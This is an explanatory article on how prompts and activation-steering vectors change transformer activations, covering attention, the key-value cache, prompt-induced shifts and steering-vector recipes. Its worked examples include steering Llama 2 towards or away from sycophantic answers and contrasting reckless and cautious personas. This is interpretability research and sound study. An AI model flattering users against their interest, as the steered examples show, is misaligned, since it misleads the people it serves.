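# How prompts steer transformer activations at inference

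## What a prompt can change inside a transformer

A steering prompt is text added to a language model's input to change how the model responds. It may be an instruction, a description of a character to play, or a few worked examples. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it can affect the response only through the model's activations, the vectors that the model computes for each piece of text as it produces an answer. In activation steering, researchers change the activations directly while the model runs, most often by adding a vector to them. Either method can, for example, make a model more flattering without retraining. Understanding how similar the two methods are inside the model requires some knowledge of the transformer, the network design used in nearly all large language models.

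### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The tokens added this way form the response, and a response position is a token's place in it.

Each token enters as an embedding, a vector from a fixed table with one entry per token. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares an embedding to a context-free definition, because "bank" gets the same one whether the text concerns money or rivers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so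 the vector at a given position is a running total, known as the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into next-token probabilities.

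Write $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. This vector, for one position at one layer, is what "activation" means in work on steering. A layer computes

$$\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathbf{h}_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{u}_i + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(\mathbf{u}_i).$$

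(Models also rescale the vector before each part. The rescaling treats every position on its own, and the formula leaves it out.)

The attention part takes in the streams of all positions up to $i$, whereas the MLP takes in only the stream at position $i$. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which was designed for translation. Its MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets the negative entries to zero and multiplies by a second matrix, treating each position "separately and identically". Newer models often use a smoother function than the cut at zero, but the MLP is still a function of one position's vector. Its output at token 40 can depend on token 39 only if attention has already moved information from token 39 to token 40.

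### Attention, the causal mask and the cache

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies every position's stream by three learned matrices to get a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$. For position $i$ it compares the query there with the key of each position $j$ up to $i$, turns the comparisons into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

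$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, \mathbf{v}_j.$$

$d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix that maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. The left-hand formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For instance, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, which almost stops learning.

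The layer's output at position $i$ is the sum of its heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues describe heads as moving information from one token's stream to another's, and they point out that this involves two separable operations. The weights $a_{ij}$ determine which positions a head draws on, while the value matrix and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with the phrase "A scared, winged creature". If a head's query at "creature" matches the keys of adjectives, the head gives high weight to "scared" and "winged" and adds a compressed version of their streams to that of "creature". The next word is then more likely to be "darts" than "strolls". The example is simpler than most real heads, which can perform several functions at once.

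The sums stop at $j = i$ because the causal mask prevents each position from taking in anything from a later one. The software sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The order of the text therefore matters for steering prompts. If an instruction comes before the user's question, its activations, including its keys and values, are the same whatever the user asks. Its activations do depend on the question if it comes afterward, as in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), a comparison of prompting with activation steering.

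The mask also reduces the computation needed for generation. Later tokens never alter the activations of earlier ones, so the model needs to compute each token's keys and values only once, and the software stores them in a key-value cache. Li, Wang and Chen (2026) describe two phases in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how serving systems manage this cache. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, and every attention layer writes each token's keys and values to the cache. During decoding, the model produces one token per step. The new token's query is compared with all the keys in the cache, and its own key and value are added. Some systems let requests that begin with identical text share the same cache entries, which works only because of the mask.

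The entries are large. Li and colleagues give figures for a model with the shape of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, and 128 numbers in each key or value. Each token therefore takes up $2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 = 163{,}840$ numbers, and a twelve-token instruction takes up about two million. After prefill, the instruction can affect the response only through those numbers, through whatever information the question's tokens have already taken from it, and through the words the model has produced since.

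### Two routes from prompt to response

Suppose a model runs twice on the same question, with the same response text so far, but only one run has a steering prompt before the question. Each response position holds the same token in both runs, so it starts from the same embedding. The weights are also the same. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026), a paper on allocating computation separately to prefill and decoding, explains that the same layer matrices serve every position, while the keys and values depend on the tokens already processed. In the first layer, even the query at a given response position is identical, and the only difference is that the keys and values it attends to include the prompt's in the steered run.

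The first difference between the runs must then enter through the output of the first attention layer. The MLP above it receives a changed vector and so adds something different. From the second layer on, the queries, keys and values at this position differ too, and the difference may grow, shrink or change direction from layer to layer. The MLPs can reshape it considerably, but only after attention has introduced it. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), a study of activation steering that imitates prompting, relies on the same fact, that activations access the information in a steering prompt only through self-attention.

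Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from the embedding to next-token probabilities. It cannot move information between positions, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which, and an instruction earlier in the text cannot affect its predictions. Adding MLPs would improve its predictions from the current token, but it still could not respond to earlier parts of the prompt.

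The argument needs one qualification, because a prompt placed before the question shifts every token after it to a later position. The original 2017 transformer adds a code for position to each embedding, so this shift alone changes a token's starting vector. Llama models and many others instead use position when comparing queries with keys, so that only the distance between two tokens counts, and the starting vector stays the same.

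The prompt also acts through the response text, which the comparison above held fixed but which varies in ordinary use. If the prompt changes the opening word from "While" to "What", every later position has different text before it, and the response might well continue in the new direction even if someone deleted the prompt at that point. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) shows the influence of response text in Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta. Given a multiple-choice question with an answer letter already filled in, the model typically went on to justify that answer, even where the answer flattered the user and the model would ordinarily have disagreed. Activation steering has the same side effect, as *One Token Can Be Enough* notes, since any token it changes becomes context for the rest. Researchers who want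 to isolate the effect of attention therefore feed the same response text to both runs.

### Steering by prompt and steering by activation

Heyman and Vandeputte define the two methods by a common goal, which is to bring out some attribute in the response without changing the weights. Prompt steering adds instructions or examples to the original prompt. Activation steering intervenes on the activations themselves, and in its commonest form it adds a vector:

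$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + c\,\mathbf{z}.$$

The direction of the steering vector $\mathbf{z}$ represents the desired behaviour, and the steering coefficient $c$ sets how far to move the activation in that direction. Later layers then process the altered activation as they would any other.

Flattery, which the literature calls sycophancy, can illustrate both methods. One of the system prompts used by Panickssery and colleagues reads "You are an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good." Suppose a user then proposes eating nothing but dessert and asks for an opinion. During prefill, the model computes keys and values in every layer for the dozen or so tokens of the instruction. The question's tokens come later, so the model draws on those keys and values when it processes them, and it stores keys and values for them too. At each response position,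 every head in every layer then weighs the instruction's tokens against the rest of the context and adds the resulting mixture to the residual stream. The weight on the instruction can differ from head to head and from one word of the response to the next.

The activation method removes the instruction from the text. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B Chat the dessert question and added a sycophancy vector at layer 13, at every position after the question. With a coefficient of 2, the reply called the idea great and praised it for saving the trouble of cooking. With a coefficient of −2, the reply declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat. These two replies only illustrate the effect. A prompt and a vector that share a name can have different effects. On multiple-choice questions, with the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, the flattering prompt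 raised the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.67, while adding the vector with a coefficient of 1 lowered it to 0.60.

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which makes a steering vector by subtracting one set of activations from another. They subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on "Love", then added a multiple of the difference while the model continued "I hate you because". The model produced a declaration of love. Methods from 2020 and 2022 had already steered models through their activations, but they needed a trained classifier or a fresh optimisation for each vector. In December 2023, Panickssery and colleagues averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs, which reduces the noise from any single pair.

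Such an average is a difference in means. For sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 multiple-choice questions and ran each one twice, once ending in the letter of the flattering answer and once in the letter of the other. They recorded the activation at the letter, at one chosen layer, and computed

$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\mathbf{h}(\text{question}_n, \text{flattering letter}) - \mathbf{h}(\text{question}_n, \text{other letter})\Big].$$

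The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, hence the name. Anything the two versions of a question share, such as topic and wording, largely cancels. "A" and "B" produce different activations whatever they stand for, so the effect of the letter cancels only if each letter marks the flattering answer about equally often. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, they could always separate them by letter. A separation by behaviour appeared about a third of the way up the layers. They chose the layer for steering by testing every layer on held-out questions. In the smaller model, layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect.

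The recipe does not require answer letters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors taken from prompts alone, from answers alone and from both together, and compares reading the last token with averaging over all tokens. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) asked each question in a neutral form and again with a wrong suggestion from the user, then took the mean difference between the activations at the last token of the prompt. The resulting vector is the average change that the added suggestion made to the activations at that token. The paper chose the sign and size of the coefficient by trial on separate questions, rather than assuming that subtracting the vector would make the model resist the suggestion.

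They also added the vector only at that last token, not during the response. It can still affect later positions, because the altered stream changes the keys and values in the layers above, which later positions read from the cache through attention. A steering vector can therefore spread through a model by the same mechanism as a prompt, although it starts as something far smaller. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) compares their memory use. A prompt takes up more memory with every token, because each token adds keys and values in every layer, while a steering vector remains one vector, scaled and added in place.

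A prompt acts at many positions and in many layers, through attention weights that vary from token to token, whereas a steering vector is a single addition to the activations. This raises the question of when the two are equivalent.

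## Writing the prompt's effect as an added vector

Activation steering already has the form of an addition. To put a prompt's effect in the same form, Heyman and Vandeputte use a subtraction. They start from an original prompt $x$ and a steered version $x'$, which might be the same question with "You are an agreeable assistant" in front of it. The model generates a response $y'$ from $x'$. They then run the model on $x'$ followed by $y'$, and again on $x$ followed by the same $y'$. In the second run the software supplies each token of $y'$ in turn, whatever the model would have chosen itself, a practice that machine-learning researchers call teacher forcing. Each response token now has two activations at every layer, and the prompt-induced shift is the difference between them:

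$$\Delta_i^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}(x'y') - \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}(xy').$$

Here $i$ counts tokens from the start of the response, so it refers to the same word in both runs, even though that word comes later in the longer text. Moving a term across gives

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}(x'y') = \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}(xy') + \Delta_i^{(\ell)}.$$

The activation with the prompt equals the activation without it plus a vector, Δ. This is true by definition, even for a prompt of random letters, because Δ is the difference between the two activations. Writing the effect this way doesn't save any computation, since finding Δ requires running the model with the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that Δ has an exact formula, but a complicated one that depends on the model's weights, both prompts and the response so far. The simplicity of Δ matters more, because only a simple Δ could come from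 something much smaller than the prompt.

### Accumulated and local shifts

In a deep network, "without the prompt" can mean more than one thing. Suppose the prompt changes a token's activation in layer 3, and a researcher wants to know the prompt's effect in layer 10. The researcher could compare against activations that the prompt never influenced, or against activations that already include the change from layer 3. Heyman and Vandeputte define a shift for each case.

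The accumulated shift compares the steered run with a run that never contained the steering prompt, so at layer 10 it includes everything that layers 1 to 10 have done with the prompt. The local shift isolates layer 10 by running that layer twice on the activations that the steered run produced at layer 9. The first pass is ordinary, and the second replaces the activations of the steering prompt's tokens with those of an unsteered run, so the response tokens can no longer attend to the steering prompt itself.

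Write $P'$ for the steering prompt's activations as they enter layer $\ell$, and $\varnothing$ for their absence. Write $H'$ for the activations of the question and response in the steered run, $H$ for the same in the unsteered run, and $F$ for the layer's output at position $i$. Then

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}} = F(P', H') - F(\varnothing, H), \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{loc}} = F(P', H') - F(\varnothing, H'),$$

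and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}} = \Delta_{\mathrm{loc}} + \big[F(\varnothing, H') - F(\varnothing, H)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the effect of the earlier layers' shifts. Each layer adds to a running total, so this term contains the accumulated shift from the layer below, plus any change that shift causes in what the layer adds. For instance, a token might enter layer 10 with a shift of (2, 0). That shift might change the MLP's output by (0, 0.5), and attention to the prompt might add another (1, 0). The local shift is then (1, 0) and the accumulated shift is (3, 0.5). In the first layer, the bracketed term is zero, so the two shifts are equal. In later layers, the accumulated shift can grow even where the local shift is zero, and the local shifts need not sum to the accumulated shift.

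The accumulated shift at a layer helps explain how the model represents an attribute such as flattery at that layer's output, while the local shifts help explain how the layers built that representation. To replace the prompt, a vector added at a single layer must supply the accumulated shift. Heyman and Vandeputte note that this vector can fully reproduce the prompt's effect only if the later layers take nothing more from the prompt. A method that adds a vector at every layer should supply the local shifts, because the lower additions already carry through to the upper layers and adding the accumulated shift each time would count them repeatedly.

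### From a free vector to a constant one

The residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model, has 5,120 numbers per token, so describing the shifts at one layer over a 100-token response takes 512,000 numbers unless the shifts follow a pattern. The table lists possible patterns from the weakest assumption to the strongest, with Heyman and Vandeputte's numbering for those they numbered.

| Assumption | Form of $\Delta_i$ | Numbers needed |
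|---|---|---|
| A free vector for each token | $\Delta_i$ | 512,000 |
| A few directions (here four) | $c_{i1}\mathbf{z}_1 + \dots + c_{i4}\mathbf{z}_4$ | 20,880 |
| One direction, varying coefficient (3.1) | $c_i\,\mathbf{z}$ | 5,220 |
| The same, with a coefficient readable from the token's own activation (3.1 and 3.2a) | $c(\mathbf{h}_i)\,\mathbf{z}$ | 10,241 if $c$ is linear |
| One direction, equal size, same sign (3.1, 3.2 and a condition on sign) | $c\,\mathbf{z}$ | 5,120 |

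The fourth pattern takes more numbers than the third, but the same numbers work for any response. The 100 coefficients in the third pattern describe a single response, and finding them requires running the model with the prompt. Assumption 3.1 alone therefore gives a compact description of what a prompt did. A substitute that works without the prompt requires Assumption 3.2a or 3.2.

If the added vector can be different for every token, it can fit any measurement. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, provides some support for the more restrictive claim that the vectors lie along a few directions. Nadaf ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under two system prompts, one describing a writer who gives reckless guidance and the other a writer who gives cautious guidance. Averaging the difference in activations over the response tokens,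 for 12 pairs of prompts and 24 layers, gave 288 difference vectors for each of four subject areas. Their stable rank, the total squared length divided by the part along the leading direction, was between 2.01 and 2.33, so the leading direction accounted for 43 to 50 percent of the total. That is a large share for one of 5,120 dimensions, but half or more of the total lies along other directions. The figure is only a rough guide to the shifts at one layer, because averaging hides variation between tokens and pooling 24 layers may add directions that aren't needed to describe any single layer.

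A steering vector can also combine several directions. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference in means between unsafe and safe responses, and found that it included components related to refusal. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Their vectors came from different texts rather than from a prompt's effect on the same text, but a prompt that asks for several things at once could well produce a similar mixture.

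#### One direction

Heyman and Vandeputte base Assumption 3.1 on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Researchers have found many directions that bring out a behaviour when added to the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte argue that the model plausibly uses the same directions when it follows a prompt. If a layer has a direction for the attribute, they argue, one direction should reasonably approximate the prompt's effect there.

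A direction that produces a behaviour need not be the one that a prompt uses. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven prompt formats on the same questions. The vectors from all seven formats had a positive effect on average, and no format clearly outperformed the rest. Yet the cosine similarity between their vectors, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Nearly perpendicular vectors can steer about equally well, so success at steering is weak evidence about the direction of Δ. To test Assumption 3.1, a researcher has to compare the shifts themselves.

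The assumption fails if tokens need different kinds of changes. An instruction to answer in German, for example, must favour different words at different points in the sentence, and a single direction is unlikely to work for all of them. Instructions containing numbers are also difficult, because "Include two sections" and "Ensure that your response is in 3 sections" concern the same attribute but require different responses. Heyman and Vandeputte found several types of formatting instruction for which training a one-direction substitute barely brought it closer to the prompt's activations, and they suggest allowing a few directions instead. Averaging doesn't help where the directions differ. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked worst for behaviours whose individual activation differences pointed in scattered directions. Across all 36 behaviours, steering shifted the model away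 from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions.

#### A coefficient from the token's own activation

Assumption 3.2a is that the size of a token's accumulated shift is a function of its activation at the same layer before steering. One of the two reasons Heyman and Vandeputte give is that large shifts occur at recognisable kinds of token, such as the ends of sentences, so the activation probably contains enough information to predict the shifts.

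Their other reason is that the prompt acts on a response token only through attention weights, which compare the token's query with the prompt's keys. If the prompt comes first, its keys are the same for every question, so fixed parameters could replace them. The query is a linear function of the activation, so the dot product of those parameters with the activation could estimate how strongly the prompt acts on that token.

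This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. The query in a layer comes from the steered activation that enters the layer, whereas 3.2a uses the unsteered activation that leaves it. The accumulated shift also combines many heads over many layers, each with its own queries and keys. And the softmax divides by a sum over every token in the context, so the weight on the prompt depends on the other tokens too. The assumption could still hold if the unsteered activation already reflects the relevant context, which it may, since earlier attention layers helped produce it. It fails if two tokens have nearly the same unsteered activation but shifts of very different size.

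#### Equal size everywhere

Heyman and Vandeputte take Assumption 3.2 from earlier steering methods, which add the same vector at every position they steer. They offer no other argument for it, and their measurements contradict it. Work on caching also gives reason to expect the shifts to differ between positions. *RelayCaching* (2026) finds that when a system reuses the keys and values of some text after the text before it has changed, most tokens' entries stay similar to freshly computed ones, but a few differ a lot. Some of these are near the start of the reused text, and the locations of others depend on the content.

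Assumptions 3.1 and 3.2 together do not guarantee constant steering. Under 3.1 each shift is $c_i\mathbf{z}$, with length $|c_i|\,\|\mathbf{z}\|$. Equal lengths imply only that $|c_i| = |c_j|$, so the coefficient may be $+c$ at one token and $-c$ at another. Heyman and Vandeputte say that the two assumptions reduce to constant steering, but this also requires every coefficient to have the same sign. Assumption 3.2a also leaves the sign open, because it too concerns only size. Their own steering function avoids this problem by returning only nonnegative coefficients, which are then scaled by one number for the whole response.

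Suppose three response tokens have shifts of (4, 0), (0.4, 0) and (2, 0). They share the direction (1, 0), so Assumption 3.1 holds exactly, with coefficients 4, 0.4 and 2. The constant vector with the least squared error is their mean, about (2.13, 0). It misses the second shift by 1.73, more than four times the error of 0.4 from adding nothing. Over the three tokens together, the mean still removes about 68 percent of the squared error, so constant steering can score well overall while making one token much worse.

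Whether 3.2a holds here depends on the unsteered activations. If they are (1, 2), (3, 0.2) and (0, 1), each coefficient is twice the activation's second entry, so a linear function recovers all three coefficients. If the first two tokens had the same unsteered activation, no function of it could return both 4 and 0.4. Suppose instead that two tokens have shifts of (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The shifts lie on the same line and have the same size, but their mean is zero, and adding the same vector to both tokens can't bring one closer to its prompted activation without moving the other further from its own.

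Adding the same vector $\mathbf{b}$ to every activation also leaves the difference between any two of them unchanged, since $(\mathbf{h}_1 + \mathbf{b}) - (\mathbf{h}_2 + \mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2$. A prompt that changes the distances between activations must therefore do more than add a constant vector. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, found that prompts do change these distances. They gave language models texts and vision-language models images, paired each with different questions, and recorded the activation at the last input token. In one vision-language model, asking how many people were in an image arranged the images' activations by the number of people, but asking whether there were any people did not.

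One constant vector still explained the largest share of the change between prompts. To recover most of the new arrangement, however, Cheng and Kriegeskorte needed an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and then adds a vector:

$$\mathbf{h} \longrightarrow M\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = (M - I)\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. The shift depends on the activation, much as in 3.2a, but its direction can now vary along with its size. A token's own activation might therefore predict its shift even where Assumption 3.1 fails. Their result concerns different inputs at one position, so how the shift varies along a response is a separate matter.

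### Choices that change the measured shift

The value of Δ depends on what the researcher subtracts. An empty baseline leaves the steering prompt out. A neutral baseline, $n$, has another instruction in its place, perhaps a plain request to answer the question. With the same response text throughout, the two are related by

$$\mathbf{h}(x'y') - \mathbf{h}(xy') = \big[\mathbf{h}(x'y') - \mathbf{h}(ny')\big] + \big[\mathbf{h}(ny') - \mathbf{h}(xy')\big].$$

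The shift from an empty baseline thus includes the last bracket, which is the effect of having any instruction at all. The empty baseline is the right one for replacing the prompt with a vector, because the vector must supply everything the prompt did. But if the goal is to find a direction that represents flattery, the last bracket is a contaminant. Some researchers use an opposite prompt as the baseline instead, as Nadaf did with reckless and cautious writers. This cancels much of what the two prompts share, but you can't tell from the result how much of the difference comes from each prompt.

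A closely matched baseline can greatly change what the subtraction reveals. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) subtracted activations in Phi-2, a small language model, and listed the words that the difference favoured. Comparing "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" brought out food words from layer 8 onward. When Tuomi instead subtracted the average of 100 ordinary sentences from a sentence about a hot dog, food words became clear only from about layer 24. The baseline can also affect how simple the shift looks. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments, switching between narrow yes-or-no questions rotated and mixed the activations more than other prompt changes did.

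A prompt at the front moves every later token to a new position, and this shift can itself change the activations. Many models encode position by rotating each query and key through an angle that depends on where the token is. *KVCOMM* (2025), a method for sharing caches between AI agents, has to undo this rotation before comparing a token's keys at two positions, because the rotation can otherwise produce a difference orders of magnitude larger than the effect of context. The residual stream is less affected, since position influences attention in these models only through the distance between tokens. But the prompt still changes the distance from later tokens to anything before it, such as a marker at the start of the text.

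The first token needs care because its activation is unusually large. In Phi-2, Tuomi measured its length at about 941 at layer 8, against roughly 45 for other tokens. If a word of the question comes first in an empty baseline but later in the steered run, subtracting its two activations mostly measures this anomaly. The capital letter on the first word also matters. When Tuomi changed "The" to "the" in only one of the two dog sentences, the cosine similarity between the difference at the last word and the one measured after a shared introduction fell from 0.85 to 0.64. A neutral prompt with the same number of tokens, after the same opening marker, avoids most of these problems. Prompts are hard to match exactly, and Nadaf records the remaining difference in prompt length.

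#### Whose response the runs share

Heyman and Vandeputte measure the shift on the response that the steered prompt produced. Where they have judges for the attribute and for coherence, they discard most of the responses that fail. The shift then describes successful steering, on the kind of text that a substitute would have to produce. However, the unsteered run processes the same flattering words, and its activations may already reflect the flattery, which would make the measured shift smaller later in the response. Nadaf instead generates the text under a neutral prompt, so neither of the contrasting prompts influences the wording, but the model then processes words that the steering prompt might never have produced. Nadaf points out that a difference measured this way shows that the activations encode the framing but doesn't establish that the model would act on it.

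Most recipes for steering vectors don't hold the text fixed at all. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) follows a common one. Its researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B 20 questions, each under five system prompts that encouraged a behaviour and five that discouraged it, and sampled five responses for every combination. They removed responses that had not followed their prompt and took the difference in means over the remaining response tokens. If $y$ is a response to the baseline prompt and a bar denotes an average, the result is

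$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}(x'y') - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(xy) = \big[\bar{\mathbf{h}}(x'y') - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(xy')\big] + \big[\bar{\mathbf{h}}(xy') - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(xy)\big].$$

The first bracket is the average prompt-induced shift. The second is the effect of different words in the responses, and it would remain even if the model could not attend to the prompt while processing the response. It may help with steering, since words of praise probably push a model towards more praise, but it isn't part of Δ.

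Differences in wording can change activations substantially. Tuomi compared a sentence about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture, both ending in the same adjective, and found that their layer 1 activations at the last word differed by a vector of length 3 to 5. When one sentence ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", the length rose to about 30. Averaging over many responses removes accidental differences, but not the effect of words that one group consistently uses more often. Hiramatsu and colleagues reduce the problem by pairing each token's activation with the most similar activation from the contrasting text before subtracting, which is unnecessary when the two texts are identical.

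#### Shifts in the question

A prompt placed before the question also shifts the activations of the question's tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte note that any token which follows the steering prompt and appears in both runs has its own Δ. If the prompt comes after the question, the causal mask prevents it from affecting the question's tokens. The response tokens attend to the question tokens, so part of their accumulated shift may have reached them through the question. A substitute that deletes the prompt and steers only the response leaves the question's keys and values unchanged, so in the layers above the intervention, the response tokens attend to a question processed without the instruction to flatter.

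The local shift, by contrast, leaves out this indirect route. Both of its passes use the question's activations from the steered run, so whatever arrives through them in a given layer cancels when one pass is subtracted from the other. A layer can therefore have a local shift of zero at a response token and still carry information from the prompt to that token.

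## Working out what attention adds at one layer

Attention is the only part of a layer that brings in information from the steering prompt's tokens, so the local shift begins in the attention heads. In *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, He, Ma and colleagues (2021) derived a short, exact formula for the change in one head while comparing methods that adapt a model by training a few added parameters. They were studying trained vectors placed before the text, but the algebra uses only keys and values, so the formula also holds for an ordinary prompt.

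### Splitting one head's output

Consider one head at one response position. Let $P$ be the set of steering-prompt tokens and $C$ the set of all other tokens that the position can attend to, including itself. Before the softmax normalises the weights, token $j$ has the weight $w_j = \exp(\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d_k})$. Adding these up within each group gives

$$W_P = \sum_{j \in P} w_j, \qquad W_C = \sum_{j \in C} w_j, \qquad s = \frac{W_P}{W_P + W_C}.$$

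The prompt share, $s$, is the fraction of the head's attention at this position that goes to the steering prompt. Now let $\mathbf{o}_P$ be the output the head would have if it could attend only to the prompt, and $\mathbf{o}_C$ the output it would have if it could attend only to everything else:

$$\mathbf{o}_P = W_O \sum_{j \in P} \frac{w_j}{W_P}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \mathbf{o}_C = W_O \sum_{j \in C} \frac{w_j}{W_C}\,\mathbf{v}_j.$$

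In the full softmax, a prompt token has the weight $w_j/(W_P + W_C)$, which equals $s\,w_j/W_P$. Any other token has the weight $(1-s)\,w_j/W_C$. The head's output is therefore $s\,\mathbf{o}_P + (1-s)\,\mathbf{o}_C$. Without the prompt, the same query would give $\mathbf{o}_C$, so the prompt changes the head's output by

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = s\,\mathbf{o}_P + (1-s)\,\mathbf{o}_C - \mathbf{o}_C = s\,(\mathbf{o}_P - \mathbf{o}_C).$$

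The query affects this change in two ways. It sets $s$, according to how well it matches the prompt's keys compared with all the other keys, and it sets the weight of each prompt token within $\mathbf{o}_P$. At one position it might match the key of "agreeable" best, and at another the key of "assistant". Because $\mathbf{o}_P$ is always a weighted average of the prompt tokens' value vectors, a twelve-token instruction gives each head only twelve vectors to combine.

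The term $-s\,\mathbf{o}_C$ dilutes what the head would have produced without the prompt. Attention weights sum to one, so attention to the prompt reduces attention to the rest of the text. He et al. contrast this with adapters, small trained networks inserted into a model, which add their output without reducing anything. A steering vector also adds without diluting.

The table works through some small cases with $\mathbf{o}_P = (0, 1)$ throughout.

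| Case | $W_P$ | $W_C$ | $s$ | $\mathbf{o}_C$ | Change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | (1, 0) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| Query matches the prompt better | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Other content in the context | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | (0, −1) | (0, 0.4) |
| More context | 1 | 19 | 0.05 | (1, 0) | (−0.05, 0.05) |

A better match with the prompt makes the change in the head's output larger but doesn't alter its direction. Different content in the context rotates the change by 45 degrees because the output loses a fifth of a different $\mathbf{o}_C$, while the prompt still contributes $s\,\mathbf{o}_P = (0, 0.2)$, as in the starting case. In every case, the prompt moves the head's output a fraction $s$ of the way along the straight line from $\mathbf{o}_C$ to $\mathbf{o}_P$.

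The same split appears in work on shrinking the key-value cache, where *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) calls $W_P$ and $W_C$ attention mass. The split implies that a smaller block of keys and values can replace the prompt in a given head, whatever text comes later, if it reproduces both $\mathbf{o}_P$ and $W_P$ for each query. Reproducing $\mathbf{o}_P$ alone isn't enough. *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) discusses a cache that holds several patients' records, each compressed separately. If a record loses mass in compression, some of its share of attention goes to the other records, even if its own content is preserved exactly. In the starting case, halving $W_P$ while keeping $\mathbf{o}_P$ intact would cut the share from 0.2 to 0.11.

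### When the change is close to one fixed vector

A fixed vector can reproduce a head's change only if $s(\mathbf{o}_P - \mathbf{o}_C)$ is about the same at every response position. This happens most simply when $s$, $\mathbf{o}_P$ and $\mathbf{o}_C$ all stay steady.

A steady $\mathbf{o}_P$ is plausible. It is guaranteed for a one-token prompt, and it holds approximately if the prompt's tokens have similar values or if the head always divides its attention among them in similar proportions. A steady $\mathbf{o}_C$ is less likely, because it is an average over text that grows with each token, with weights that depend on the query. Its variation matters less if $\mathbf{o}_C$ is much shorter than $\mathbf{o}_P$. Because $s$ multiplies both vectors, the direction of the change depends on $\mathbf{o}_C$ even when $s$ is small.

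If $\mathbf{o}_P$ is steady and $\mathbf{o}_C$ is steady or negligible, but $s$ varies, then the change keeps one direction and varies in size, as in Assumption 3.1, with the prompt share $s$ as the coefficient. Because $s$ is never negative, the sign problem that complicated constant steering doesn't arise within such a head.

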